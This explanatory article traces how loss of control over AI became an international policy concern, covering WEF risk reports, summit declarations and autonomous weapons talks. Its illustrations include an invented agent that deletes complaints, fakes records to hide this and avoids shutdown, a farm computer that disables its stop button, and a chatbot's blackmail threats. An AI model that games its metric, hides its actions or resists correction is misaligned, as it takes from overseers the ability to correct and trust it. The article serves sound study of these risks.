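# Loss of control over AI as a concern in international policy, from the 2010s to 2026

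## What loss of control means and who discusses it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Mathematicians began writing about the possibility in the early 1950s. It reached international policy in the mid-2010s, when the World Economic Forum discussed it in its risk reports and diplomats at the United Nations began to ask how much a person must decide when a weapon selects its own targets. Governments have discussed it at a series of AI summits since 2023, and by 2026 the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models covered it. Severe loss of control remains hypothetical, so officials have had to base their arguments on theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents.

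Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first summit, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to perform many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary uses a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". If engineers could stop a system only by switching off a country's data centres for a week, regaining control would be extremely costly, but the path would be clear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower threshold, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a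 system's behaviour. In the EU's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the test is whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Uuk and colleagues summarise a scheme by Charlotte Stix and co-authors that grades loss of control by the severity of the harm and the difficulty of interrupting it. A "deviation" does little harm and people can easily stop it. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, and in "strict" loss of control, they can hardly interrupt it. The scenarios in the Safety Report belong at the strict end. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. According to Bengio and colleagues, some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring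 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Active and passive forms

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight (the arrangements that let people monitor a system and step in). It might disable a monitoring tool, produce false accounts of its actions or copy itself to other computers. Bengio and colleagues describe passive loss of control as a scenario in which "broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control through over-reliance on AI". In this scenario, the systems do not resist oversight. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributes the lapse in supervision to decisions that are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight".

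A ministry that lets an AI system rank every benefit claim can lose control of it even if it keeps an off switch. If no official has read a claim file for five years, and 200,000 payments a week depend on the ranking, nobody can tell whether the system is doing its job, and switching it off would be too disruptive. People can easily drift into this kind of dependence. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions automation bias.

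The active form has received more attention. It can be intended, when someone designs or instructs a system to escape control, or unintended. The 2025 edition notes that researchers have concentrated on the unintended kind. The 2026 edition limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and covers related concerns in a separate chapter on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues leave the passive form out of their assessment. Other work addresses it as gradual loss of control, the slow transfer of decisions and influence from people to AI systems.

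### How a badly chosen goal becomes a control problem

Most accounts of active loss of control start from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Suppose a telephone company gives an AI agent (a system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction) access to its complaints database and tells it to minimise complaints. The company scores the agent by the number of complaints open at the end of each day, usually 400. The agent can delete a complaint in a fraction of a second, but to resolve one it must trace the fault, arrange a repair and wait for the customer to confirm that the line works. It can therefore bring the count to zero on the first evening by deleting all 400 complaints, which it could not do by resolving them.

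The agent has done exactly what the score rewards. The company used the number of open complaints as a stand-in for the number of unhappy customers, but an agent could lower the first without lowering the second. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible tips out its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

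A better instruction does not always fix the problem, because a system can also learn the wrong goal from good examples, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a computer game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, a complaints agent whose training cases all ended with a refund might learn to pay refunds and leave the telephone lines broken.

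The consequences of the error depend on the agent's abilities and surroundings. If the agent can edit only the database, and a manager reads the records every Monday, the error is a nuisance. The company loses a few days of complaints, restores a backup and rewrites the instruction. If the agent also runs the website, it can score even better by taking down the complaint form. The manager then sees no new complaints on the dashboard and may need weeks to find out why.

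The problem is harder when an agent can predict how its supervisors will react. If the manager discovers the deletions on the seventh day of a 30-day month and restores the 400 complaints, the daily counts for the month add up to 24 × 400, or 9,600. If the agent instead keeps ten invented complaints open each day, so that the records look normal and the manager never investigates, the counts add up to 10 × 30, or 300. The agent therefore scores far better by concealing the deletions, although nobody asked it to. For the same reason, it would score better by preventing a shutdown if the shutdown would bring the complaints back.

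Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They describe the environment in terms of the importance of what the system is connected to, its access to resources such as the internet or cloud computing, and its permission to take actions such as running code or moving money. Misalignment accounts only for the propensity. An aligned system stays controllable, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but people may also keep control of a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. Policymakers can therefore work on permissions and monitoring before anyone has solved alignment.

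### Misuse, malfunction and present harms

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, where the system does what its user asks. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters is in full control of it. Misuse can become loss of control when the user sets out to create an uncontrolled system, for example by releasing an agent with orders to earn money, copy itself and evade shutdown. Weeks after the release, that user may be as unable to stop the agent as everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts deliberate release of highly agentic systems among the routes to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list possible motives, including malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a system whose restrictions a user wants to remove.

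People can notice and correct an ordinary malfunction, such as an invented figure in a report or a program that crashes. Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, but they treat it separately from unreliability because the severe scenarios require a system to undermine the measures that would normally catch a fault. Their borderline example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Its developers had not intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it had no means of carrying out the threats. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. The episode shows that a released product can have a goal or habit nobody chose, but it provides little evidence about whether such a product could resist people trying to correct it.

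Present harms are those caused by AI already in use, such as discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. Many documents call them near-term harms. They differ from loss of control mainly in timing and evidence. Russell and colleagues already made a similar division in their 2015 research agenda, between short-term priorities, including unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons, and long-term priorities for systems that might surpass people in most cognitive tasks. The 2026 Safety Report leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

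Some present harms nevertheless look like the early stages of passive loss of control. In one clinical study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% roughly three months after AI support was introduced. This harms patients if the software fails. It also weakens oversight, because clinicians who have lost the skill are worse at judging the AI's diagnoses. A single study cannot show how far the effect would go or how long it would last.

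### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The same year, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The American mathematician Norbert Wiener doubted that people would know when to do this. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and argued that a machine may finish its work long before anyone understands what it has done. In his example, a bottle factory run for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped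 six months earlier. Wiener concluded that, because correction may come too late, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, was more hopeful. In 1965 he called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, because it could design its own successors. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it, but writers who quote the line usually leave this out, according to an essay on Gizmodo. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had proposed that there should eventually be a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

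The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these scattered remarks into a systematic argument in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) sets out its steps. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. Whatever the final goal, certain intermediate goals help to reach it, including self-preservation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. The argument also covers how fast a system's intelligence might grow, which Bostrom treats as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and one project might pull far ahead of all others. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people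 across most intellectual tasks, could then impose whatever goal it happened to have. Bostrom expected catastrophe unless its designers had chosen that goal with great care.

The early objections that Brundage collects concern how fast and how high this climb would go. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread over too many places for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the case for a link between effort and growth. Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the International AI Safety Report, suggested in 2015 that complexity might limit machines as it limits human minds. These objections do not affect the claim that an agent with a bad goal has reason to avoid correction. If they are right, though, people would have more time to notice such an agent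 and a better chance of stopping it.

### What the forums can produce

No international body has the authority over AI that Good had in mind. The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings together company heads, politicians and academics, publishes reports that can bring a risk to the attention of ministers and boards. Governments do not vote on these reports, and nobody has to act on them. The International AI Safety Report is also informational and makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but its writers had full discretion over the text.

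Governments that sign a summit declaration make a political commitment. No court enforces it, and a government that breaks it risks mainly its reputation. Declarations can still have practical results, such as the International AI Safety Report, which governments mandated at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. It shows how many states hold a view but creates no legal duty, even for those that vote for it. The UN weapons talks could in principle lead to a treaty, which would bind the states that ratify it, but the talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can hold them up.

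The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of four such risks. Companies choose whether to sign the code, so Bengio and colleagues are correct to call it non-binding. But the Act's duty applies either way, and companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

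## How the argument reached the World Economic Forum, 2014–2018

### How the Forum makes its risk reports

Since 2006 the World Economic Forum has published a yearly report on global risks shortly before its January meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Forum staff write most of the text. Two companies that sell insurance and risk advice, Marsh & McLennan and Zurich Insurance Group, help steer the work, and academics from Singapore, Oxford and Pennsylvania advise on it. Outside specialists contribute short boxes on single topics.

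The rankings in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) come from a survey of the Forum's own network in business, government, universities and charities, and of members of a professional body for risk managers. The Forum received 989 responses in September and October 2016 and discarded those that were less than half complete, leaving 745. Almost half of the remaining respondents worked in business and about a tenth in government. Only 16% gave technology as their field. Respondents rated 30 risks by how likely each was to occur within ten years and how much damage it would do, and the Forum averaged their answers.

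This method could hardly register a fear of losing control over AI. Leading researchers did not expect human-level AI for decades, well beyond the ten-year limit, and the list of risks had no entry for loss of control. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* listed AI only as an example of "massive and widespread misuse of technologies", alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. Respondents did not rank that entry in the top ten for either likelihood or damage. By 2017 the Forum had reworded it as "adverse consequences of technological advances", which covered unintended harm but still grouped AI with geo-engineering. Loss of control therefore entered the reports through the boxes and chapters, whose authors the Forum chose.

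### The people who carried the argument

In 2014 only a few academics worked on the problem full time, and many of them knew each other. Nick Bostrom, who had just published *Superintelligence*, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the leading textbook on AI. Both advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn had helped found.

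The acknowledgements in the 2015 edition show how close this circle was to the World Economic Forum. Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute, sat on the advisory board and wrote the box on synthetic biology. Tallinn belonged to a Forum council on risk and resilience that contributed to the edition. Forum staff interviewed Rees and Russell while preparing it, and Russell wrote the box on AI with Bernhard Petermeier, a Forum employee. The acknowledgements do not show who first suggested the AI box. When the edition came out, the Cambridge centre (CSER) noted with approval that its authors, who included Russell, "reinforce the message" of Bostrom and Russell.

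Also in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit co-founded by Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Nearly 7,000 people signed the letter, which was based on a research agenda that Russell and colleagues had drafted with the participants of a conference. They summarised the problem of control as the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In the near term this concerned cars and weapons that a person may need to take control of, and in the long term, systems that might resist being fixed.

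Russell and colleagues, like Bostrom, expected a capable system to avoid being switched off because that would interrupt its task. They called systems without this tendency "corrigible" and recommended trying to design them. They also quoted a long-running Stanford University study of AI, whose organisers had listed among its topics the fear that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences.

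Their case for starting early does not require very capable AI to be likely. People insure their homes although few burn down, so a small but real chance of such AI would justify a modest investment in research. To show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They also report that a panel of AI researchers in 2008–09 expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which a system rapidly improves itself, although its members still wanted more research on unexpected behaviour. The insurance argument works well for research grants, which are cheap. A government that wanted to restrict the technology would need a better estimate of the probability, because restrictions would also sacrifice some of the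 benefits of AI.

The letter is very unlikely to have prompted the Forum's box, because the World Economic Forum published the 2015 edition on 9 January, just as the letter was appearing. In February the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that had worked with Bostrom's institute, included AI in a list of 12 risks that threaten human civilisation. Within two months, policymakers could therefore read much the same warning from three organisations and mistake it for three independent opinions, when people from one small circle had written all three. Thousands of people signed the letter, but they were supporting a research programme, which they could do without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

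### The box on AI in the 2015 edition

Petermeier and Russell called their box "rise of the machines" but took care to correct the impression that title gives. They begin by describing how slowly AI had progressed. Computers had long played draughts as well as adults, but still lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Even so, a survey by Bostrom and a colleague had found that the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and much more capable AI within a few years or decades after that. Petermeier and Russell conclude that this transition could bring enormous gains in living standards if handled well, and could be catastrophic if not.

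They see the danger in advanced AI having goals that "subtly differ from what their inventors intended", and consider it unlikely that such AI will "suddenly become conscious and malicious", as in films. A machine more capable than people might use every resource it could get to pursue such goals. In the wording the World Economic Forum printed, people might be unable to stop it "any more than chimpanzees can stop humans from doing what they want".

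The comparison is about ability. People who clear a forest for a plantation need not hate the chimpanzees in it, but the chimpanzees still lose the forest because people can plan further ahead and have better tools. However, chimpanzees did not build human beings, choose their goals or test them in a laboratory before releasing them, whereas the makers of an AI system can do all of this. The comparison therefore describes the position of people who already face a more capable machine with access to the outside world, but it cannot show that they would get into that position.

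Petermeier and Russell then turn to problems they expected "in the nearer term". AI might replace workers faster than they could retrain, and might also be better than people at the new jobs it created. Courts would have to decide who is liable when a driverless car puts a pedestrian at risk to protect its passengers, and it was unclear who would answer for a weapon that broke the laws of war. Their last example comes from finance, where programs can make millions of decisions before anyone notices. In 2012 such a failure nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital. (The box dates it to May, but the news report it cites is from August.)

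In the Knight Capital case, the firm's own software acted too fast for its staff to correct. This was a brief loss of control over a system with very little intelligence, and it differs from the other present harms because nobody lost a job to the program or suffered discrimination. Petermeier and Russell sorted the problems by date, which separated this case from the superintelligent machine, though in both cases people cannot intervene in time.

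The chapter around the box gives policymakers a reason to act before the danger is clear. International agreement took 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical ones, so it is "never too early to start discussions". The chapter also warns that heavy regulation at an early stage can stop a useful technology from developing. It says some risks from new technologies could be existential, meaning they would endanger the future of human life. In *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies* (2015), Andrew Maynard, a specialist in technological risk, welcomed the attention but pointed out that people working on nanotechnology had struggled with the same governance questions for well over a decade.

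The World Economic Forum's summary, *Top 10 global risks 2015* (2015), leaves out much of this. It mentions AI together with synthetic biology and asks leaders for adaptive regulation that prevents "misuse and any unforeseen negative consequences", which makes AI look like any other new technology that needs rules.

### The Davos and New Champions meetings of 2015

The Forum's meetings gave the argument a more direct route to ministers and company heads. *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015), a guide by the robotics news site Robohub, lists two relevant sessions at Davos that January, neither of them televised. In one, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues discussed whether machines would make better decisions than people, and one of their four topics was "the realities of artificial superintelligence". The other, "Mastering the Machines", was about whether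 "our technologies take over". Its discussion leaders included a roboticist, a historian of science and the archbishop of Dublin. Russell was also a member of the Forum's council on AI and robotics.

In September 2015 Russell spoke at the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, the Forum's summer gathering in China. His session was titled "What If: Machines Outsmart Us All?", and the Forum described its subject as machine intelligence that advances "beyond the control of its creators". Russell's accompanying essay, *What if* (2015), opens with the session's question, but the rest argues for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack people by themselves, a subject diplomats at the United Nations were already discussing.

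Russell's essay describes insect-sized robots that armies, dictators or terrorists could release by the million. The danger comes mainly from the weapons working as their owners intend, which is misuse in the terms used here. The title and the essay therefore concern different dangers, and anyone who followed only the essay could have concluded that a weapons treaty would solve the problem of control. But weapons had a practical advantage as a topic because governments already had a forum for negotiating about them.

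### What could go wrong, according to the 2017 edition

Two years later, the World Economic Forum's report had a separate chapter on AI. Forum staff members Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck wrote it, and Russell contributed another box. The chapter starts from the open letter, which Davis and Philbeck date to late 2015, probably because the agenda by Russell and his colleagues appeared in a magazine that winter.

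Davis and Philbeck divide AI into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist, and narrow systems that solve specific problems. They call the narrow kind "artificial specialized intelligence" and abbreviate it to ASI, which most other writers use for artificial superintelligence. When they warn in the chapter of ASI applications "operating in unforeseeable ways or outside the control of humans", they therefore mean software that trades shares, writes sports summaries or keeps a car in its lane.

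Davis and Philbeck also describe AGI as "the equivalent of human-level awareness". This brings back the idea that the 2015 box was meant to dispel. The argument about badly chosen goals doesn't require a machine to be aware of anything, only to be good at finding ways to reach a goal.

Russell illustrates the problem of misspecified objectives with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. He also gives the example of a household robot that cooks the family's cat for dinner because its instructions covered the meal but did not mention the cat.

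In a second box in the chapter, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli applies the same reasoning to weapons. He starts with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, which is sensible in a game. A weapon that worked the same way would choose a plan with a 91% chance of victory that would kill 1,000 people over one with a 90% chance that would kill a single person, because deaths do not count in its objective. A commander who made that choice would break the rule of proportionality in the laws of war.

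Russell doubts that Turing's remedy of turning off the power would work against a superintelligent machine with a bad objective, because such a machine "is likely to have taken steps to prevent interruptions to its power supply".

The chapter is weaker on self-improvement. Davis and Philbeck note that forecasts for AGI ranged from the 2030s to never. They consider it "prudent – or even morally obligatory" to think about how to avoid the worst outcomes, because an AGI might work out how to turn itself into a superintelligence. They don't explain how an AGI would improve itself or what might limit the improvement. Instead they list developments that might contribute to more intelligent systems, including memories encoded in silicon, brain recordings that predict a person's next syllable with up to 90% accuracy, and a brain-inspired computer chip ordered by an American weapons laboratory. These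 examples show that computing was advancing in many directions, but none involves a system improving itself, so they don't answer the doubts of the 2008–09 panel.

Davis and Philbeck had firmer evidence for their claim that narrow systems can escape control. They cited the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, when US share prices fell suddenly and then partly recovered the same day. Automated trading played a part in both. A program that sells when prices fall can push them down further and set off other programs, possibly before a human trader has understood the first sale. Together, the programs can cause a crash that nobody wanted, even if each one does what its owner intended.

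The flash crashes show only that real systems with neither general intelligence nor a plan of their own can act faster than people can supervise them. The programs did not try to keep trading when people wanted them to stop, and markets soon worked again. On the scale of severity set out earlier, a flash crash is a loss of control that people can still interrupt. It is little evidence of how a system that resists correction would behave, and it would be wrong to treat it as a small version of a machine protecting its power supply.

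People can also lose control of a system that acts slowly. Davis and Philbeck warn of depending entirely on AI decisions "when we do not fully understand how the systems are making those decisions". They accept that removing human oversight can be efficient and is necessary for driverless cars. A venture capital firm had already appointed a program to help with its investment decisions. If the partners stopped checking the program's reasoning, that would be passive loss of control, though the chapter does not give it a name.

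Some experts had proposed keeping AI systems in a "sandbox", a test space with no connection to the outside. Davis and Philbeck objected that companies would have little incentive to do this, because some commercial products depend on outside access and could not be sold without it. ROSS, a legal assistant, had to search electronic databases. IBM's Watson read journals and delivered its services over the internet. TextRunner, a program that extracts facts from web pages, was useful because its makers let it browse the web unsupervised. This objection holds even if a secure sandbox is technically possible. Russell and colleagues had been more hopeful about such containers, at least for systems with dangerous faults. They suggested that if no general container could hold every system, engineers might design each system and its container together.

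Throughout the chapter, Davis and Philbeck also mention present harms, including lost jobs, race-related bias in search results, surveillance, and a chatbot whose makers took it offline after it posted offensive remarks. They write that existing narrow systems and the plausibility of AGI both "demand mature consideration". But they treat superintelligence as more speculative, attributing the fear of it to "some serious thinkers" and concluding that superintelligent systems are "for now, only a theoretical threat". That was a fair description in January 2017, since no experiment on a capable general-purpose system could yet have tested the claim, but it also implied to ministers that the problem could wait.

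### Russell's remedy: a machine that is unsure what people want

In his box, Russell proposes changing how engineers define the machine's task. The machine should pursue whatever people really want, but start without knowing what that is and learn by watching what they do. Because it remains unsure, it has reason to be careful and might "leave open the possibility of allowing itself to be switched off".

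An invented example shows why. A computer controls the pumps on a farm and is about to water a field overnight. It estimates an 80% chance that the farmer wants this, in which case the water is worth $100 in extra crops, and a 20% chance that the farmer has just sown the field, in which case the water will wash away $300 worth of seed. The farmer knows which is true, will hear the pumps start and can press a stop button, but the computer could disable the button first.

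| | Farmer wants water (80%) | Farmer has just sown (20%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button works | $100 | $0 | $80 |
| Button disabled | $100 | −$300 | $20 |

The computer estimates that its plan is probably right, and even without the button it would gain $20 on average. It still does better by leaving the button alone, because the farmer will press it only when the plan is wrong. Being switched off gives the computer information about its goal. A computer with the fixed objective of watering the field would disable the button if it could, because a press could only prevent it from succeeding.

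The result depends on the farmer's judgement. If the farmer does the wrong thing one time in ten, sometimes stopping useful watering and sometimes letting the seed wash away, the average with a working button falls from $80 to $66, which is still more than $20. But if the computer has watched the farm for years and is 99% sure that the farmer wants water, disabling the button yields $96 on average, while leaving it in place yields about $89. The computer then has a reason to override a person it considers less reliable than itself. This may do no harm if the computer is right about the farmer, but if its confidence is misplaced, it has removed the only way to find out.

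Russell acknowledged that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited and heterogeneous", so their behaviour is a poor guide to their wishes. A machine that watched a smoker might conclude that the smoker wanted lung disease. People also want different things, and the farmer and a neighbour downstream may disagree about the water. Russell therefore claimed only "a glimmer of hope" that engineers could one day build provably beneficial machines. He expected household robots and digital assistants to give companies a commercial reason to work on the problem, because few customers would keep an assistant that booked them into $20,000-a-night suites.

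### What the 2016 survey measured

The Forum added questions about 12 emerging technologies to the survey for the 2017 edition. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each technology was to bring significant benefits within ten years and how likely it was to have severe negative consequences. Across all 12 technologies, which included 3D printing and better batteries, the average was 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences. The Forum translates these scores into probabilities of 55% to 75% and 25% to 45%, respectively. Respondents rated "artificial intelligence and robotics" above average on both counts.

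They also chose the three technologies that most needed better governance, meaning rules, standards and institutions. More than 40% chose AI and robotics, and more than 40% chose biotechnologies. Random choices from the 12 technologies would have given each about 25%. AI and robotics also came first when respondents chose the technologies that would most worsen economic, geopolitical and technological risks.

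The World Economic Forum (2016) had already announced the ranking at a meeting in Dubai in November, with AI and robotics in first place. Its press release mentions nearly 900 experts, although the final report uses 745 responses. In the press release, John Drzik, an executive at Marsh, called existing "governance and control mechanisms" for AI "at best inadequate".

The survey shows that members of the Forum's network wanted AI governed better, but not what they wanted governments to prevent. The question was not about losing control over machines, so the figures are not evidence that business leaders feared it. A respondent worried about factory jobs, one worried about drones and one worried about loss of control after reading Bostrom would all have given the same answer. A high score also did not simply indicate a lack of rules, since biotechnology scored about as high although many countries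 already regulated it heavily.

### AI among the "future shocks" of 2018

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* introduced ten short scenarios of sudden breakdown and warned that "these are not predictions". AI is central to two of them. In "Precision Extinction", ships piloted by AI wipe out a large share of the world's fish. According to the Forum, a third of the fish people eat is already caught illegally, and automation would make poaching cheaper, especially in international waters, where there are few patrols. The ships obey their owners throughout, so the scenario describes misuse of AI on a very large scale.

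"A Tangled Web" deals with control directly. It opens by describing "AI weeds", simple programs that multiply until they choke the internet, rather than "a super-intelligence that takes control from humans". As companies rely more on code that writes other code, programs could multiply faster than people can track them. Each program might be harmless, and no owner would have much reason to clean up, just as nobody is responsible for plastic in the ocean. Online services would slow down, some governments might wall off parts of the network, and criminals might turn the weeds into weapons.

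In this scenario people lose control of a shared system without any program seeking power or resisting shutdown. An off switch on each program would not help much if nobody knew which programs to switch off. The Forum's 2018 discussion was a paragraph of speculation without data or a date. It proposed a "robust and enforceable regulatory framework" for AI but did not say who should enforce it. The Forum returned to slow losses of control like this one in its 2024 to 2026 editions.

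## Autonomous weapons and early government reports, 2014–2022

### How "human control" entered the weapons talks

Governments' first negotiations about human control of AI concerned weapons. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense told its forces to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A few months later Article 36, a small British campaign group, proposed a different standard, "meaningful human control". Diplomats discussed both ideas in May 2014 at their first meeting on the subject, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols.

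Article 36 argued that almost everyone would object to a machine that used force without human control. But a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it, without knowing what is happening on the ground, does not really control the weapon either. The group chose the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" to rule out such cases.

Suppose a drone watches a road on which 1,000 vehicles pass in a day, 10 of them military, and its software classifies 99% of vehicles correctly. It will flag about 10 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones (1% of the other 990). An operator with nine seconds for each alert can do little except approve it, and about half of the strikes will hit civilians. With five minutes for each alert, a clear image and a record of where the vehicle came from, the operator can probably reject most of the mistakes. Both cases would satisfy a rule that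 requires only that a human approve each strike.

American officials preferred to call for "appropriate" human judgement because the right amount varies with the weapon. A warship's automatic gun has to fire at an incoming missile before the crew can confirm the target, and few navies want to give up such guns. But under this wording, a government can call almost any level of judgement appropriate.

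After three informal meetings, the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States should assess risks during design and testing, guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and avoid describing the weapons as if they were human. The principles are not legally binding. They refer to "human-machine interaction", whose quality and extent may depend on the circumstances, rather than "meaningful human control". Both camps could therefore accept the text without settling their disagreement.

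### What could go wrong with an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, attributes part of this danger to training data. A system trained on one region or one enemy's equipment can fail badly in another region or against other equipment, and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading inputs. Simpler automated systems have already misidentified targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, shot the jet down, killing both people aboard.

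Fighting can also escalate faster than commanders can follow. Two fleets of patrol drones might face each other across a border, each with orders to return fire within a second. If a faulty sensor on one drone registers a shot that nobody fired, that drone fires, the other fleet responds, and within ten seconds both fleets are fighting, even though every drone after the first is doing what its owner ordered. The flash crashes that the World Economic Forum discussed in 2017 worked in a similar way, but a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, while no authority can stop both sides in a war. Garcia warns that leaders in such a crisis may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation.

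If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, it may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. The commander could not foresee the error, the programmer did not choose the target, and the manufacturer met the terms of its contract. Courts generally need proof of what an accused person knew or intended, and here each person knew only part of what happened. The guiding principles state that people remain responsible, without specifying which people.

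Most military AI in use today supports human decisions. Armies use it to sort intelligence and recommend targets, and an officer gives the order. An officer who comes to approve every recommendation has lost control in the passive sense, even though no weapon is autonomous. Garcia lists two main questions that the Geneva talks have left unresolved: how to treat these systems under the laws of war, and what meaningful human control requires.

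### Delegated force and resistance to operators

An autonomous weapon can cause all these problems while obeying its operators perfectly. Many critics think it is wrong to delegate the decision to use force at all, and would object just as much to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. People who worried about superintelligence feared instead that a system might keep going after its operators had tried to stop it.

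Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon with orders to destroy any tank in a valley, and a ceasefire begins at 12:20. The commander sends a recall signal, and a drone with a working radio turns back. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the signal never arrives, and the drone may destroy a tank at 12:30. The commander has lost control of the drone, but the drone did nothing to cause this. A drone that resisted its operators would ignore the signal, or switch off its receiver in advance, because a recall would prevent it from destroying tanks.

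These failures need different remedies. An army can deal with jamming by programming a drone to shut down if it hears nothing from its operators for 15 minutes. That safeguard would not stop a drone that can change its own timer and has a reason to. No army was known to have such a drone in 2014, and the diplomats in Geneva spent most of their time discussing the delegation of decisions to machines.

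China came closest to bringing loss of control into the talks. In a 2018 position paper, it proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five features. One was that, once someone had started the weapon, there would be "no way to terminate the device". Another was that it could learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. These two features describe loss of control in the full sense, but the definition leaves out nearly every weapon an army would want to buy, since commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop. A treaty with this definition would have allowed the drones that worried most of the other governments.

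### Nuclear weapons and the 2026 conference

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about using them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States and China had not said this together before. Their statement set up no inspections and covers only the final decision to use the weapons.

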